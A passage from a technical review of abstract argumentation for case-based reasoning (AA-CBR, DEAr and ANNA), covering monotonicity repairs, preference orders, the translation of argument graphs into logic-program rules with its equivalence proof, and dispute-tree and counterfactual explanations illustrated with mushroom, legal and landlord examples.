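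If a court convicts Ann first, as predicted, her case joins the graph with the features {homicide, self-defence, defamation}. It includes all the features of the {homicide, self-defence} acquittal but has the opposite outcome, so it attacks that acquittal. With the acquittal defeated, the old homicide conviction is reinstated and defeats the default argument. AA-CBR then predicts that Bob is guilty because of Ann's conviction, even though he has a complete defence to both charges and she had a defence to only one.

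A case does not record the reason for its outcome, so the graph can misrepresent that reason. The court convicted Ann of defamation, but the graph represents her conviction as an exception to self-defence.

Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same effect in 32 real cases from US trade secrets law. They describe two new disputes that differ only in one factor, which favours the defendant. AA-CBR predicts that the plaintiff will win the dispute without this factor and the defendant will win the dispute with it. But if the court first decides the dispute without the factor, as predicted, AA-CBR then predicts that the plaintiff will win the other dispute too. A lawyer representing both plaintiffs could therefore win both disputes by bringing the one without the factor first, without offering any new argument.

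They repair the method by leaving out cases that the graph already predicts. The algorithm starts with only the default argument and works upwards from the cases with the fewest features. It adds a case only if the current graph gets its outcome wrong. They call such a case surprising. In the example, all four original cases are surprising, so the algorithm adds them. When it reaches Ann's conviction, the graph already predicts that outcome, so the algorithm leaves the case out and the prediction for Bob remains not guilty. For coherent data, they prove that exactly one selection contains all the surprising cases and no others, and that the repaired method is cautiously monotonic.

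The repair also handles conflicting cases. The algorithm tests both cases in a conflicting pair against the same graph, and exactly one of them is surprising. When the default is "not guilty", the surprising case is the conviction, so the algorithm keeps it and drops the acquittal. The homicide defendant is still found guilty, though an accepted case now supports the verdict, and one conviction still outweighs a hundred acquittals. Paulino-Passos and Toni do not claim that the repaired method predicts better, and leave that comparison to future work.

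### Cases that never reach the default argument

In the worked example, ({b, d}, +) attacks nothing, so no path of attacks leads from it to the default argument. Paulino-Passos and Toni call such a case a spike, and they prove that removing a spike never changes a prediction. The repaired method's algorithm never adds spikes. It leaves out ({b, d}, +) because the graph already predicts + for {b, d} by the time the algorithm reaches it.

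Deleting spikes makes the graph smaller, but it also stops some of the data from affecting predictions. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni, 2025) instead adds supports between cases so that spikes can affect predictions. One case supports another if both have the same outcome, the first has strictly more features, and no case of either outcome lies between them. If A supports B and B attacks C, then A also attacks C. The method converts attacks on supporting cases in a similar way, then drops the supports and computes the grounded extension as before.

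No spikes can remain if the default argument has the least informative description. Each case either attacks or supports the cases immediately below it, depending on whether their outcomes differ or match, so following these links down from any case eventually leads to the default argument.

In the worked example, {b, d} now supports {b} and therefore attacks the default argument. This changes no prediction, because whenever {b, d} is relevant, {b} is relevant too and already defeats the default argument. Gould and colleagues give an example about diets in which the supports do matter. The default is "unhealthy", and there are four past patients:

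- {fruit}: healthy
- {fruit, excess calories}: unhealthy
- {fruit, excess calories, water}: healthy
- {fruit, excess calories, fatty food}: unhealthy

A new patient has all four features. In plain AA-CBR, the water case defeats {fruit, excess calories}, so {fruit} can defeat the default argument, and the prediction is "healthy". The fatty-food case is a spike because {fruit, excess calories} blocks its attack on {fruit}. With supports, the fatty-food case attacks {fruit}, and the prediction becomes "unhealthy".

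Gould and colleagues consider this better because the data contain more evidence for "unhealthy". But the four patients are split evenly, and only the default argument breaks the tie. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether supports improve accuracy.

A simpler way to involve the spikes would be to drop concision, the condition that blocks their attacks. AA-CBR would then predict + whenever at least one *nearest* case had that outcome, because a nearest case has no relevant attackers and would now attack the default argument directly. That rule is crude, so concision does have a purpose. But Gould and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that AA-CBR would reject the default argument as soon as any relevant case had the opposite outcome. For a new patient with only fruit and excess calories, the healthy {fruit} case is relevant, but {fruit, excess calories} still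 defeats it and the prediction is still "unhealthy".

### Features of unequal importance

Containment treats all features alike. Gould and colleagues give a medical example in their 2024 paper on preferences. Past patients with {exercise, good diet} and with {enough sleep} were in good health, a patient with {infection} was in poor health, and "poor" is the default. A new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. AA-CBR predicts good health because {infection} does not contain {exercise, good diet} and so cannot attack that case, though a doctor would probably think the infection matters more.

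One possible fix is to rank the features within a single order, comparing cases first by the important features, sleep and infection, and by exercise and diet only if these are equal. {infection} then ranks above {exercise, good diet} and attacks it, which gives the desired prediction of poor health. But {enough sleep} also ranks above {exercise, good diet}, which therefore lies between {enough sleep} and the default argument, so concision blocks the attack from {enough sleep} on the default argument.

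Suppose a new patient exercises and sleeps enough but doesn't have a good diet. The case {exercise, good diet} is therefore irrelevant, yet it still blocks the relevant case {enough sleep}. Nothing is left to defeat the default argument, so AA-CBR predicts poor health, even though every past patient who exercised or slept enough was in good health.

Gould and colleagues prove that no single partial order always works. Their method, Preference-Based AA-CBR, keeps a separate order for each group of features and ranks the orders. One case can attack another through a given order if it is strictly greater in that order and equal in every more important one. A case in between blocks the attack only if it is no greater than the attacker in *every* order. The case {exercise, good diet} has features from the less important group that {enough sleep} lacks, so it no longer blocks the attack. Both new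 patients then get the prediction the doctor would expect.

A stronger version of the nearest-case theorem can apply even when the nearest cases disagree. It relies on the preferred cases, which are the nearest cases that no other nearest case beats on the most important order where the two differ. If the data are coherent and the preferred cases have the same outcome, the method predicts that outcome. As before, the graph must be regular.

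Gould and colleagues tested the method on patients with a primary brain tumour, predicting whether the next scan would show disease progression or the patient would die. The features came from questionnaires and wrist-worn activity trackers, and the activity features had priority.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-Based AA-CBR | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Plain AA-CBR | 0.72 | 0.64 |
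| Decision tree | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| AA-CBR with a single ranked order | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Recall, the share of progressing patients that a method identified, improved most. Another version, which also used the number of earlier progressions, reached an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.75 for a decision tree with the same information. The results come from one dataset. The comparison also doesn't include the reverse ranking, with questionnaires first, so it is hard to tell whether the ranking itself helped or whether splitting the features into two groups was enough.

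### The cost of building the graph

A set of n cases has about n² ordered pairs, and checking concision for each pair may require looking at every other case. Building the graph therefore takes about n³ comparisons in the worst case. That is about 29 million for the 306 trimmed mushrooms, which a computer handles easily, but it would be 125 billion for 5,000 unmerged examples. The number is usually lower because many pairs drop out early, when their outcomes match or neither feature set contains the other. According to Gould and colleagues, preferences multiply the computation by the number of orders.

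AA-CBR only has to build the graph of past cases once. For each new case, it compares the new features with those of the n past cases, then makes one pass over the attacks. If the data are coherent, there are at most about n²/4 attacks.

How people describe the cases can matter more than any of this. In the trade secrets study, every factor favours one side, and a plaintiff who won despite a factor for the defendant would also have won without it. AA-CBR does not represent which side a factor favours, so Paulino-Passos and Toni entered each dispute once for every subset of the losing side's factors. A dispute with ten such factors becomes 1,024 cases. They say they did this only to illustrate the method and that it does not scale.

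## How the argument graph is turned into rules, and why both give the same prediction

Once ANNA has its graph of trimmed examples, it can translate the graph into a logic program with rules and exceptions. To classify a new mushroom, it adds the mushroom's features to the program as facts and checks whether the program implies that the default argument is accepted. Cocarascu and colleagues prove that this gives the same prediction as the grounded extension.

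### From attacks to rules

The procedure first gives every argument a name, with "def" for the default argument. If an argument C has features f1 to fm and attackers C1 to Ck, its rule is

```
acc(C) ← f1, ..., fm, not acc(C1), ..., not acc(Ck)
```

This means that C is acceptable if the new case has all of C's features and none of C's attackers is acceptable. The extraction goes as follows:

1. Start with the default argument.
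2. Find the labelled examples that attack the current argument, and write its rule.
3. If there are attackers, repeat step 2 for each of them.

The default argument has no features, so its rule contains only exceptions. The rule for an argument without attackers contains only features. The extraction doesn't use the new case, so ANNA can extract the program once and use it for every new mushroom.

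The procedure always finishes, because each attacker has more features than its target. With 22 kept features, no chain of attacks on the default argument can contain more than 22 examples. But the procedure can repeat a lot of work when many chains pass through the same example. Suppose 40 examples form 20 layers of two, and each example attacks both examples in the layer below. The procedure then writes more than two million rules, of which only 41 are different. A program can avoid this by keeping a list of the arguments it has already processed.

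### The rules of the running example

In the example with features a to d, ({a}, +) and ({b}, +) attack the default argument ({}, −), and ({a, c}, −) attacks ({a}, +). If these three cases have the names Ca, Cb and Cc, the procedure produces four rules, listed here from the unattacked cases up to the default argument:

```
acc(Cb) ← b
acc(Cc) ← a, c
acc(Ca) ← a, not acc(Cc)
acc(def) ← not acc(Ca), not acc(Cb)
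```

The remaining case, ({b, d}, +), gets no rule because it attacks nothing and the procedure never reaches it. The slides by Satoh and colleagues include a rule for such a case, the poisonous mushroom {red, scaly}, but it doesn't affect the prediction because its head appears in no other rule.

To classify the new case {a, d}, ANNA adds the facts `a ←` and `d ←`. The program is stratified, so its perfect model can be built layer by layer:

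| Layer | Atoms in the layer | What enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a and d, which are facts |
| 2 | acc(Cb), acc(Cc) | nothing, because b and c are missing |
| 3 | acc(Ca) | acc(Ca), because a holds and acc(Cc) does not |
| 4 | acc(def) | nothing, because acc(Ca) holds |

The model is {a, d, acc(Ca)}. It does not contain acc(def), so the prediction is +, as it was with the grounded extension.

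For an example this small, substituting the rules into one another gives the whole classifier in one line. The prediction is + if the new case has b, or has a without c, and − otherwise. Feature d never affects the prediction. Of the sixteen possible new cases, ten get + and six get −.

### The theorem and its proof

Let P be the program that the procedure extracts from the graph of a trimmed dataset with a default outcome. For a new case with trimmed features N, let P_N be P together with a fact for each feature in N. By Theorem 5.1 of the ANNA paper, AA-CBR predicts the default outcome for N if and only if acc(def) belongs to the perfect model of P_N.

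The proof shows that membership in the grounded extension and membership in the model satisfy the same recurrence. Let G be the grounded extension of the graph that includes the new case, M the perfect model of P_N, and X_A the set of features of an argument A.

In the graph, adding the new case creates no cycle, because nothing attacks it. As shown earlier, an argument in a finite graph without cycles belongs to G exactly when none of its attackers does. The new case itself belongs to G, and it attacks A exactly when A has a feature that is not in N. Therefore:

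(1) A is in G if and only if X_A ⊆ N and no labelled attacker of A is in G.

In the program, M contains the head of every rule whose body holds, and the layer-by-layer construction adds no other atoms. A feature is in M exactly when it is in N, because only the added facts have features as heads. If the extraction reaches A, there is exactly one rule with the head acc(A). Its body consists of A's features and a "not" for each labelled attacker. Therefore:

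(2) acc(A) is in M if and only if X_A ⊆ N and no labelled attacker B of A has acc(B) in M.

We still have to show that A is in G exactly when acc(A) is in M, for every A that the extraction reaches. We use induction on the height of A, which is the length of the longest chain of attacks among labelled examples that ends at A. If the height is 0, A has no labelled attackers, and both (1) and (2) reduce to X_A ⊆ N. If the height is greater than 0, every labelled attacker of A has a smaller height and the extraction reaches it too, so we can assume that the claim holds for the attackers. The right-hand sides of (1) and (2) then agree, so the claim also holds for A.

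For the default argument, this means that ({}, −) is in G exactly when acc(def) is in M. AA-CBR predicts − when ({}, −) is in G, and the rules predict − when acc(def) is in M, which proves the theorem.

Cocarascu and colleagues presented the result at a workshop in Stockholm in July 2018, and their printed proof is looser. They assign the rules to layers correctly, then cover rules with a missing feature, arguments that nothing attacks, and arguments attacked by those. For everything else, they rely on an "iteration over rules" without stating an induction hypothesis. This includes arguments such as ({a}, +) in the running example, which is acceptable because its only attacker has failed. For the last rule, they state that acc(def) is provable *only if* none of its exceptions is. They omit the converse, which the proof also needs, but it follows immediately because the rule has no other conditions.

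The proof uses only the absence of cycles, which the 2018 definition guarantees even for incoherent data. The theorem therefore also holds for such data, although the paper assumes coherence throughout.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem shows that the argument graph and the rules give the same prediction when both use the same trimmed examples. The autoencoder chooses the features before either predictor is applied, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they were chosen well.

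The theorem shows that ANNA's graph and rules give the same predictions, not that ANNA is equivalent to a neural classifier. "Rule extraction" in machine learning often means deriving rules from a trained network, but ANNA derives them from a graph of examples. Cocarascu and colleagues also trained neural classifiers on the mushrooms, including one that reused the autoencoder's weights. These scored differently from ANNA, so they must have classified some mushrooms differently. The paper gives only one set of scores for ANNA because, by the theorem, its two predictors always give the same prediction.

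The translation also relies on how AA-CBR defines relevance. A rule can represent the new case's attacks by listing features because the new case attacks an example exactly when it lacks one of the example's features. DEAr, as Cocarascu and colleagues define it, allows other notions of irrelevance. With those, each rule would need a condition such as "this example is relevant" instead of the features, and someone would have to work out which examples meet it before running the program.

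### The mushroom program

For one of the runs with 5,000 training mushrooms, Cocarascu and colleagues describe the extracted program. The graph has 306 trimmed examples, but the program has only 13 rules. They print three of them, here with the attacked argument after the ^ sign:

```
acc(def) ← not acc(131^def), ..., not acc(34^def)
acc(131^def) ← f1, ..., f10, not acc(2504^131)
acc(2504^131) ← gill-size broad
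```

Under the first rule, a mushroom is edible unless at least one of seven exceptions applies. The paper names two of them, examples 131 and 34. Example 131 applies to mushrooms with ten particular features, which the paper doesn't identify, unless example 2504 also applies. Example 2504 has no exceptions.

The seven exceptions are the poisonous examples that attack the default argument. By concision, these are the ones that contain no smaller poisonous example. Every poisonous example with at least one kept feature therefore has all the features of one of the seven, so the seven cover the poisonous training mushrooms. The other five rules handle edible examples that the seven would wrongly classify as poisonous, and any exceptions to those.

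If the 13 rules are the full output of the procedure, at most 12 of the 306 examples appear in them. The other 294 or more have no chain of attacks leading to the default argument, so they cannot affect any prediction. The program is therefore much smaller than the graph and takes less computation to run, since classifying a mushroom requires checking 13 rules instead of comparing it with 306 examples.

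The individual rules are less concise. Each rule includes every kept feature of its example, even features that may have nothing to do with poison. A mushroom with only nine of the ten features in the rule for 131 doesn't meet that exception, so ANNA predicts that it is edible unless another of the seven exceptions applies. Duch's four rules for the same data use only eight binary features in total. Satoh and colleagues list rule simplification as ongoing work, and the ANNA paper leaves it to future work.

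### Why one rule lists a single feature

The printed rule for example 2504 doesn't match the formal procedure. Example 2504 attacks example 131, so it must have all ten features of 131 and at least one more. The procedure would give

```
acc(2504) ← f1, ..., f10, gill-size broad
```

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it can be worked out from the atom names. The atom acc(2504^131) refers to 2504 only as an attacker of 131, and it appears only in the rule for 131. That rule already requires f1 to f10. If one of them is missing, the rule for 131 fails regardless of 2504. If all ten hold, the short and long rules for 2504 both depend only on broad gills.

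The same shortening works at any depth. Suppose C attacks B, and the rule for C^B lists only the features that C has and B lacks. Whenever all of B's features hold, this short list holds exactly when all of C's features do. If they do, the same reasoning applies to C's attackers. The reasoning starts at the default argument, which has no features, so the condition that all its features hold is always met. Shortening the rules therefore does not change the predictions.

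Short rules without the tied names could give wrong predictions. Take ({a}, +), ({b}, +) and ({a, b}, −), and call them Ca, Cb and Cab. Cab attacks both of the others. As an attacker of Ca it needs only the extra feature b, and as an attacker of Cb it needs only a. With one shared name, the program would contain both

```
acc(Cab) ← b
acc(Cab) ← a
```

For the new case {a}, the second rule makes Cab acceptable even though b is missing. Cab then blocks Ca, and the program predicts −. AA-CBR predicts + because ({a}, +) matches the new case exactly. With separate names, acc(Cab^Ca) requires b, so Ca is not blocked and the program also predicts +. The drawback is that an example can have several rules, one for each argument it attacks.

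### Dung's correspondence

Dung had already shown in 1995 how to turn any argumentation framework into a logic program. His translation consists of a fact attack(A, B) for every attack, together with two rules that are the same for every framework:

```
acc(X) ← not defeat(X)
defeat(X) ← attack(Y, X), acc(Y)
```

Dung thought of an argumentation system as two units, one that generates the arguments and attacks and one that decides which arguments are acceptable. The second unit has only two rules. An argument is acceptable if nothing defeats it, and an acceptable argument defeats any argument it attacks. ANNA's rules follow the same pattern, with each argument's attackers written directly into its rule.

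Dung's translation would make each new mushroom another argument, with an attack fact for every irrelevant example. ANNA's contribution is to put the features into the rules instead, so a new mushroom adds at most 22 facts and the program contains no attacks from the new case.

Dung also translated logic programs back into arguments. Each argument consists of a conclusion and the "not" assumptions that suffice to derive it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. In the running example with the facts a and d, acc(Ca) follows from the assumption "not acc(Cc)", and acc(def) follows from "not acc(Ca)" and "not acc(Cb)". The argument for acc(Ca) therefore attacks the argument for acc(def), which recovers the attack that the rule came from.

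Dung's result is more general than Theorem 5.1 because it allows cycles. It shows that the grounded extension corresponds to the program's well-founded model, in which an atom can be true, false or undefined. If A and B attack each other and there are no other attacks, acc(A) and acc(B) are both undefined, and neither argument is in the grounded extension. ANNA's program is stratified, so no atom is undefined and the simpler perfect model is enough.

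Cycles do arise in DEAr when the data are incoherent. For the two homicide defendants, one convicted and one acquitted, ANNA's procedure would alternate between the two cases forever. If it skipped arguments it had already processed, it would produce

```
acc(def) ← not acc(conviction)
acc(conviction) ← homicide, not acc(acquittal)
acc(acquittal) ← homicide, not acc(conviction)
```

This program is not stratified. For a new defendant charged with homicide, its well-founded model leaves all three acc atoms undefined. The default verdict "not guilty" is therefore not provable, so the prediction is "guilty", as it was with the grounded extension. The equivalence thus still holds when the graph has cycles if the well-founded model replaces the perfect one, but the objectionable verdict remains.

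### Learning the same rules without a graph

De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025), in *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning*, learn the rules directly from the cases, without the graph. They use assumption-based argumentation (ABA), in which rules may rely on assumptions, and an argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

In the running example, the method starts with the two arguments that should be −, the default argument and ({a, c}, −). These give two candidate rules, "− always" and "− if a and c". The first makes the second redundant, so the method deletes the second. But "− always" also covers the three + cases, so the method adds to the rule an assumption that exceptions can defeat.

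The + cases then become the examples of exceptions, with the candidate conditions "a", "b" and "b and d". The method deletes "b and d" because "b" already covers it. The condition "a" wrongly covers ({a, c}, −), so the method gives it its own assumption, with the exception "a and c". This produces four rules equivalent to ANNA's. Deleting redundant conditions has the same effect here as concision in the graph.

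De Angelis and colleagues prove that for coherent data the learned rules always predict what AA-CBR predicts. They also claim that the learned rules are identical to a direct translation of the graph, apart from names and similar details. This claim is slightly too strong, because their translation includes a rule for every attack, even attacks on cases that cannot affect the default argument. In the mushroom cap example, {red, scaly, convex} attacks {red, scaly}, so the translation includes a rule for this attack, but the learner has already deleted the condition "red and scaly" and never produces that rule. The extra rule cannot change a prediction, so the result about predictions still holds.

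A proposed version for incoherent data uses stable extensions instead of the grounded extension. It predicts the default outcome if at least one stable extension gives every past case its recorded label and gives the new case the default outcome. For the homicide defendants, the learned rules contain two assumptions that can defeat each other. The new defendant is guilty in one stable extension and not guilty in another, and both extensions fit the past verdicts. The prediction is therefore "not guilty", the opposite of DEAr's. This restores the presumption of innocence, but it also means that one acquittal is enough for a "not guilty" prediction even against a hundred convictions.

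## The explanations: rules and disputes

ANNA's rules and its argument graph always give the same answer on whether a mushroom is edible, but they explain it differently. The logical explanation lists the rules that decide the case and the features that trigger them. The dialectical explanation, which comes from the graph, is a debate between two imaginary speakers who cite mushrooms from the training data.

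### One mushroom explained in both ways

Cocarascu and colleagues consider a mushroom that has all ten features (f1 to f10) of poisonous example 131 and also has broad gills. The mushroom lacks at least one feature of each of the other six poisonous examples that attack the default argument.

The logical explanation consists of the mushroom's features and the rules for the default argument, example 131 and example 2504. Exception 2504 applies because the mushroom has broad gills, and it cancels exception 131. None of the other six exceptions applies, so the mushroom is edible. A complete proof would also name a missing feature for each of those six.

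In the dialectical explanation, a proponent claims that the mushroom is edible and an opponent claims that it is poisonous. The proponent starts with the default argument. The opponent cites example 131, a poisonous mushroom with the same ten features. The proponent replies with example 2504, an edible mushroom with those ten features and broad gills. The opponent has no answer, so the proponent wins.

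The proponent can also reply that an example is irrelevant because it has a feature the new mushroom lacks. This reply answers the other six poisonous examples, so the complete debate has 15 moves: the opening claim, seven objections and seven replies.

The opponent can use the same kind of reply. If the mushroom had narrow gills, example 2504 would be irrelevant, example 131 would be accepted, and ANNA would predict "poisonous".

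### Dispute trees

A dispute tree is a precise version of such a debate. Čyras and colleagues used these trees for AA-CBR in 2016, and DEAr uses the same definition:

1. The root is a move by the proponent, in this case the default argument.
2. Below each of the proponent's moves, the opponent plays every argument that attacks it.
3. Below each of the opponent's moves, the proponent plays at most one argument that attacks it.

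A tree is admissible if the proponent answers every objection and no argument appears on both sides. It is maximal if the proponent leaves an objection unanswered only when no argument attacks it. Every admissible tree is therefore maximal.

An admissible tree explains the default outcome, and a maximal tree explains the other outcome. The proponent has the burden of proof and must answer every objection, because the opponent needs only one unanswered objection to win.

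Čyras and colleagues prove that the default argument is in the grounded extension exactly when it has an admissible tree. In a graph without cycles, this also follows from the step-by-step construction. Every branch of an admissible tree ends with a proponent's argument that nothing attacks, so the grounded extension contains it. Arguments already in the extension then defend each of the proponent's arguments higher in the tree against every attacker, so the extension contains those too, including the default argument.

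For the converse, suppose the default argument is in the extension. When an argument enters the extension, arguments from earlier steps attack all its attackers. The proponent can always reply with one of these, and the debate ends because the number of steps is finite. No argument appears on both sides, because the proponent uses only accepted arguments and accepted arguments never attack one another.

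In the running example, the default is −, the new case is {a, d} and the prediction is +. The maximal tree has two branches below the default argument:

| Opponent's objection | Proponent's reply | Opponent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ({a}, +) | ({a, c}, −) | The new case lacks c |
| ({b}, +) | The new case lacks b | none |

The objection from ({a}, +) stands, so the default argument fails. The new case appears on both sides, which a maximal tree allows.

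### When a maximal tree misleads

Čyras and colleagues accept any maximal tree as an explanation of the non-default outcome, which is too generous. Their own example involves a landlord who wants to know whether his room should rent for £800 to £900 a month. The default + means that it should. The room is small and has an en-suite bathroom, the flat is open-plan, and the building has a gym. There are three past rooms:

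- {small}: outside the price range
- {small, en-suite}: inside
- {small, open-plan}: inside

The proponent can answer the objection about size with either of the last two rooms, so the prediction + has two equally good explanations.

Suppose the data also contain ({gym}, −) and ({small, en-suite, gym}, −). The proponent has no answer to the gym objection, so the prediction becomes −. In one maximal tree, the proponent answers the size objection with the en-suite room, but the opponent counters with the small en-suite room with a gym. The landlord would see two successful objections, one about size and one about the gym. But the proponent could have answered the size objection with the open-plan room, so only the gym objection actually succeeds.

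Arbitrated dispute trees, which Čyras and co-authors introduced in 2019, avoid this problem. *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) defines them for the general version of AA-CBR. Each argument in the tree is either winning, meaning that the grounded extension contains it, or losing. A winning argument has all its attackers as children, all of them losing, while a losing argument has exactly one child, an attacker that wins. The landlord's tree has only two nodes, the default argument and the room with the gym that defeats it.

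These trees can also be much shorter. For the mushroom with narrow gills, four nodes are enough: the default argument, example 131, example 2504 and the new mushroom. The mushroom with broad gills still needs all 15 nodes, because the default argument wins only if it survives every attack.

### Counterfactuals

A dispute can also suggest what would have changed the prediction. In the DEAr paper, Cocarascu and colleagues illustrate this with two examples, ({a}, o₂) and ({a, b}, o₁). The default outcome is o₁, and the new example is {a, d}. The proponent claims o₁, and the opponent cites ({a}, o₂). The proponent replies with the more informative ({a, b}, o₁), but the opponent points out that the new example lacks b, so DEAr predicts o₂.

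They derive a counterfactual from this dispute: if the new example had b instead of d, the outcome would be o₁. This is correct, because ({a, b}, o₁) would then be relevant and the opponent's last answer would no longer work.

However, the counterfactual changes more than it needs to. Adding b while keeping d also gives o₁, and so does removing a, because ({a}, o₂) then becomes irrelevant. DEAr predicts o₂ only for examples that have a and lack b, so d makes no difference. Someone given this explanation might wrongly conclude that d had counted against them.

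With other data, removing d could change the outcome. If we add ({b, d}, o₂) to the two examples, {a, b} still gets o₁, but {a, b, d} gets o₂ because no argument attacks the new example. Running the classifier again on any proposed change is therefore safest. Cocarascu and colleagues leave a general definition of counterfactuals to future work.

Sometimes a counterfactual works as advice. In another example from Čyras and colleagues, a landlord wants more than £900 for a small en-suite room. The only past room that supports this price also had high-speed internet, so the landlord could read the dispute as advice to add it. Installing it would change the prediction, but a single past room is weak evidence that tenants would pay more. Such advice is useless for mushrooms, because nobody can change features such as gill size.

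People may also read too much into a counterfactual. In a hypothetical example from Paulino-Passos and Toni, an applicant aged 50 with an income of £50,000 gets credit, and the explanation is that an applicant aged 75 with £43,000 would not. A reader who takes this to be the smallest change that would alter the decision will expect an applicant aged 65 with £45,000 to get credit. But the system may refuse that applicant, and the reader then has to give up a conclusion that seemed to follow from the explanation.

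### One prediction or the whole classifier

Cocarascu and colleagues claim that ANNA can explain both its predictions and the model it has learnt. This is true for the part that makes the predictions. The 13 mushroom rules describe the classifier for every combination of the 22 kept features. They also explain the prediction for a particular mushroom when its features are added as facts.

The graph of past examples describes the same classifier, but less conveniently, because most of its examples don't affect any prediction. A dispute tree shows the part of the graph that is relevant to classifying one new mushroom.

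That part can still determine other predictions. Paulino-Passos and Toni describe how to reuse an arbitrated tree for a second new case. We delete the first new case from the tree, follow each branch down from the default argument, and find the last argument on it whose features the second case has. If all these last arguments are winning, the second case gets the same prediction as the first. If any of them is losing, the tree doesn't determine the second case's prediction.

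In the running example, the arbitrated tree for {a, d} is a single chain in which the default argument loses to ({a}, +), which defeats ({a, c}, −) with the help of the new case. For {a, b}, the last relevant argument is ({a}, +), which is winning, so the prediction is again +. For {a, c} and {a, b, c}, the last relevant argument is ({a, c}, −), which is losing, so the tree doesn't determine either prediction. It is right to leave both open, because {a, c} gets − and {a, b, c} gets +.

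The tree for {a, d} therefore covers the four new cases that have a and lack c. The tree for {b} covers all eight cases that have b, and the tree for {a, c} covers all six that get −. Together, the three trees determine all sixteen predictions. Paulino-Passos and Toni did not measure how often trees can be reused on real data.

They prove that trees reused in this way never contradict the classifier or one another, and that what an earlier tree settled still holds when more trees are added. This is the monotonicity in their title, and it assumes that the past cases stay the same.

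### What happens when cases are added

Adding a past case can overturn both a prediction and its explanation. In the landlord's original example, suppose a small, en-suite room in an open-plan flat turns out to be outside the price range. The opponent can use this room to answer both of the proponent's replies, so the prediction changes to − and neither of the two old explanations works.

If the same room had been inside the range, the prediction and both explanations would not change. Neither explanation would mention the room, even though it would be the past room most similar to the landlord's. Concision stops it from attacking ({small}, −), because the en-suite room and the open-plan room already do so with fewer features.

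The effect of added cases also matters to people who contest predictions. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes local contestability, where a user can correct a mistake about one input, from global contestability, where the correction persists and improves later predictions about other inputs. A case added to AA-CBR persists, because the same graph is used for every later case, but it may not improve later predictions. In the example of homicide and defamation, adding one correctly predicted conviction made AA-CBR predict a conviction for a second defendant who had a complete defence.

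### Faithful, but to what?

ANNA's explanations are faithful to its argument-based predictor by construction, but they don't cover how the autoencoder selects features. For example, no rule or dispute explains why ANNA kept broad gills and dropped 104 other features.

The explanations also don't justify the individual rules. In their survey, Čyras and colleagues describe how early expert systems explained a decision by listing the inference rules behind it. Critics found that these lists lacked a rationale for each step. ANNA's logical explanations have the same limitation. For instance, the rule for example 131 includes no reason why its ten features should indicate poison.

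In *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, Berman (2024) adopts a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim rests on data, which are facts about the case, and on a warrant, a general statement that connects the facts to the claim. For example, the claim that Sam is introverted can rest on the datum that Sam dislikes danceable music and the warrant that people with such tastes are generally introverted.

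A single training example can be enough to create one of ANNA's rules, even though the rules look like warrants. Trimming can merge many mushrooms into one example, but the explanation doesn't show whether example 2504 represents one mushroom or hundreds. If one poisonous mushroom were mislabelled as edible, and no other training mushroom had the same kept features, the data would remain coherent and the mistake could cancel exception 131 for every later mushroom with those features. The dispute would look just as convincing as one based on hundreds of correct labels. Printing the number of mushrooms behind each argument would be an easy improvement.

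Explanations can also be too long. Cocarascu and colleagues warn that those with tens of arguments may become too complicated for people. Čyras and colleagues estimate that building a dispute tree for n arguments and f features takes at most about n^(f²) steps. With ANNA's 22 features, the exponent is 484, so this limit is too high to be of much use, although the edible mushroom's tree has only 15 nodes.

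To shorten the trees, Čyras and colleagues propose lean explanations, which leave out past cases that share no feature with the new one. Suppose the default is −, the new case is {B}, and a thousand past cases each have outcome + and one feature other than B. The full tree has a thousand objections, each with the reply that it is irrelevant, while the lean tree contains only the default argument. Čyras and colleagues count the objections as separate explanations, but by their own definition they all belong to one tree. Lean explanations help less with mushrooms, where an irrelevant example may share nine of its ten features with the new mushroom and so stay in the lean tree.

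### Tests with people

None of this shows whether people understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. The DEAr paper reports no test with users, and Čyras and colleagues and Paulino-Passos and Toni leave such tests to future work. There seems to be no published user study of explanations from ANNA, DEAr or AA-CBR.

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) tested related kinds of explanation in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*. They asked eight physicians from two hospitals to assess explanations for ten real patients who had temporarily lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were epileptic seizures, fainting and psychogenic seizures. The explanations followed three templates. One named two features that supported the diagnosis, one described changes that would lead to each of the other diagnoses, and one gave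 reasons for ruling those diagnoses out.

We can learn little about dispute trees from the study, because its explanations came from a probabilistic model and standard explanation tools rather than from a graph of attacking cases. They were also much shorter, with two features per statement, a number that Liedeker and colleagues support with earlier research, compared with ten in ANNA's rule for example 131.

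The researchers also made the study's explanations somewhat less faithful to the model. If the tool's two most influential features were not among those that medical experts considered relevant, the researchers replaced them with less influential ones that were. This makes an explanation sound more sensible to a physician, but it can hide that the model relied on something odd. ANNA's disputes contain no such substitutions, so physicians might well like them less even when they are more useful for finding errors.

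*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) describes a 97-participant study that comes closer to a debate. One group received a single explanation from a household assistant called Roomie. The other could challenge Roomie's answers with four different counterarguments and stop whenever they liked. But the participants questioned an assistant about its behaviour, not a classifier about past cases.

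Berman knew of no evidence that the kind of argumentation he proposes helps people work with AI systems. He also cites research in which explanations made people rely too much on a system or had no effect on their accuracy. Over-reliance is a particular worry with disputes because the proponent's victory can make a wrong prediction seem to have survived serious criticism. A good test would include wrong predictions and measure how often people notice them with and without the dispute.

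## How accurate the predictions are

Cocarascu and colleagues claimed in 2018 that ANNA is more accurate than neural networks and decision trees, and easier to explain. ANNA did score higher in their experiments, but in large part because the competing methods did so badly. The mushroom data are so easy that several ordinary methods classify every test mushroom correctly, which ANNA doesn't.

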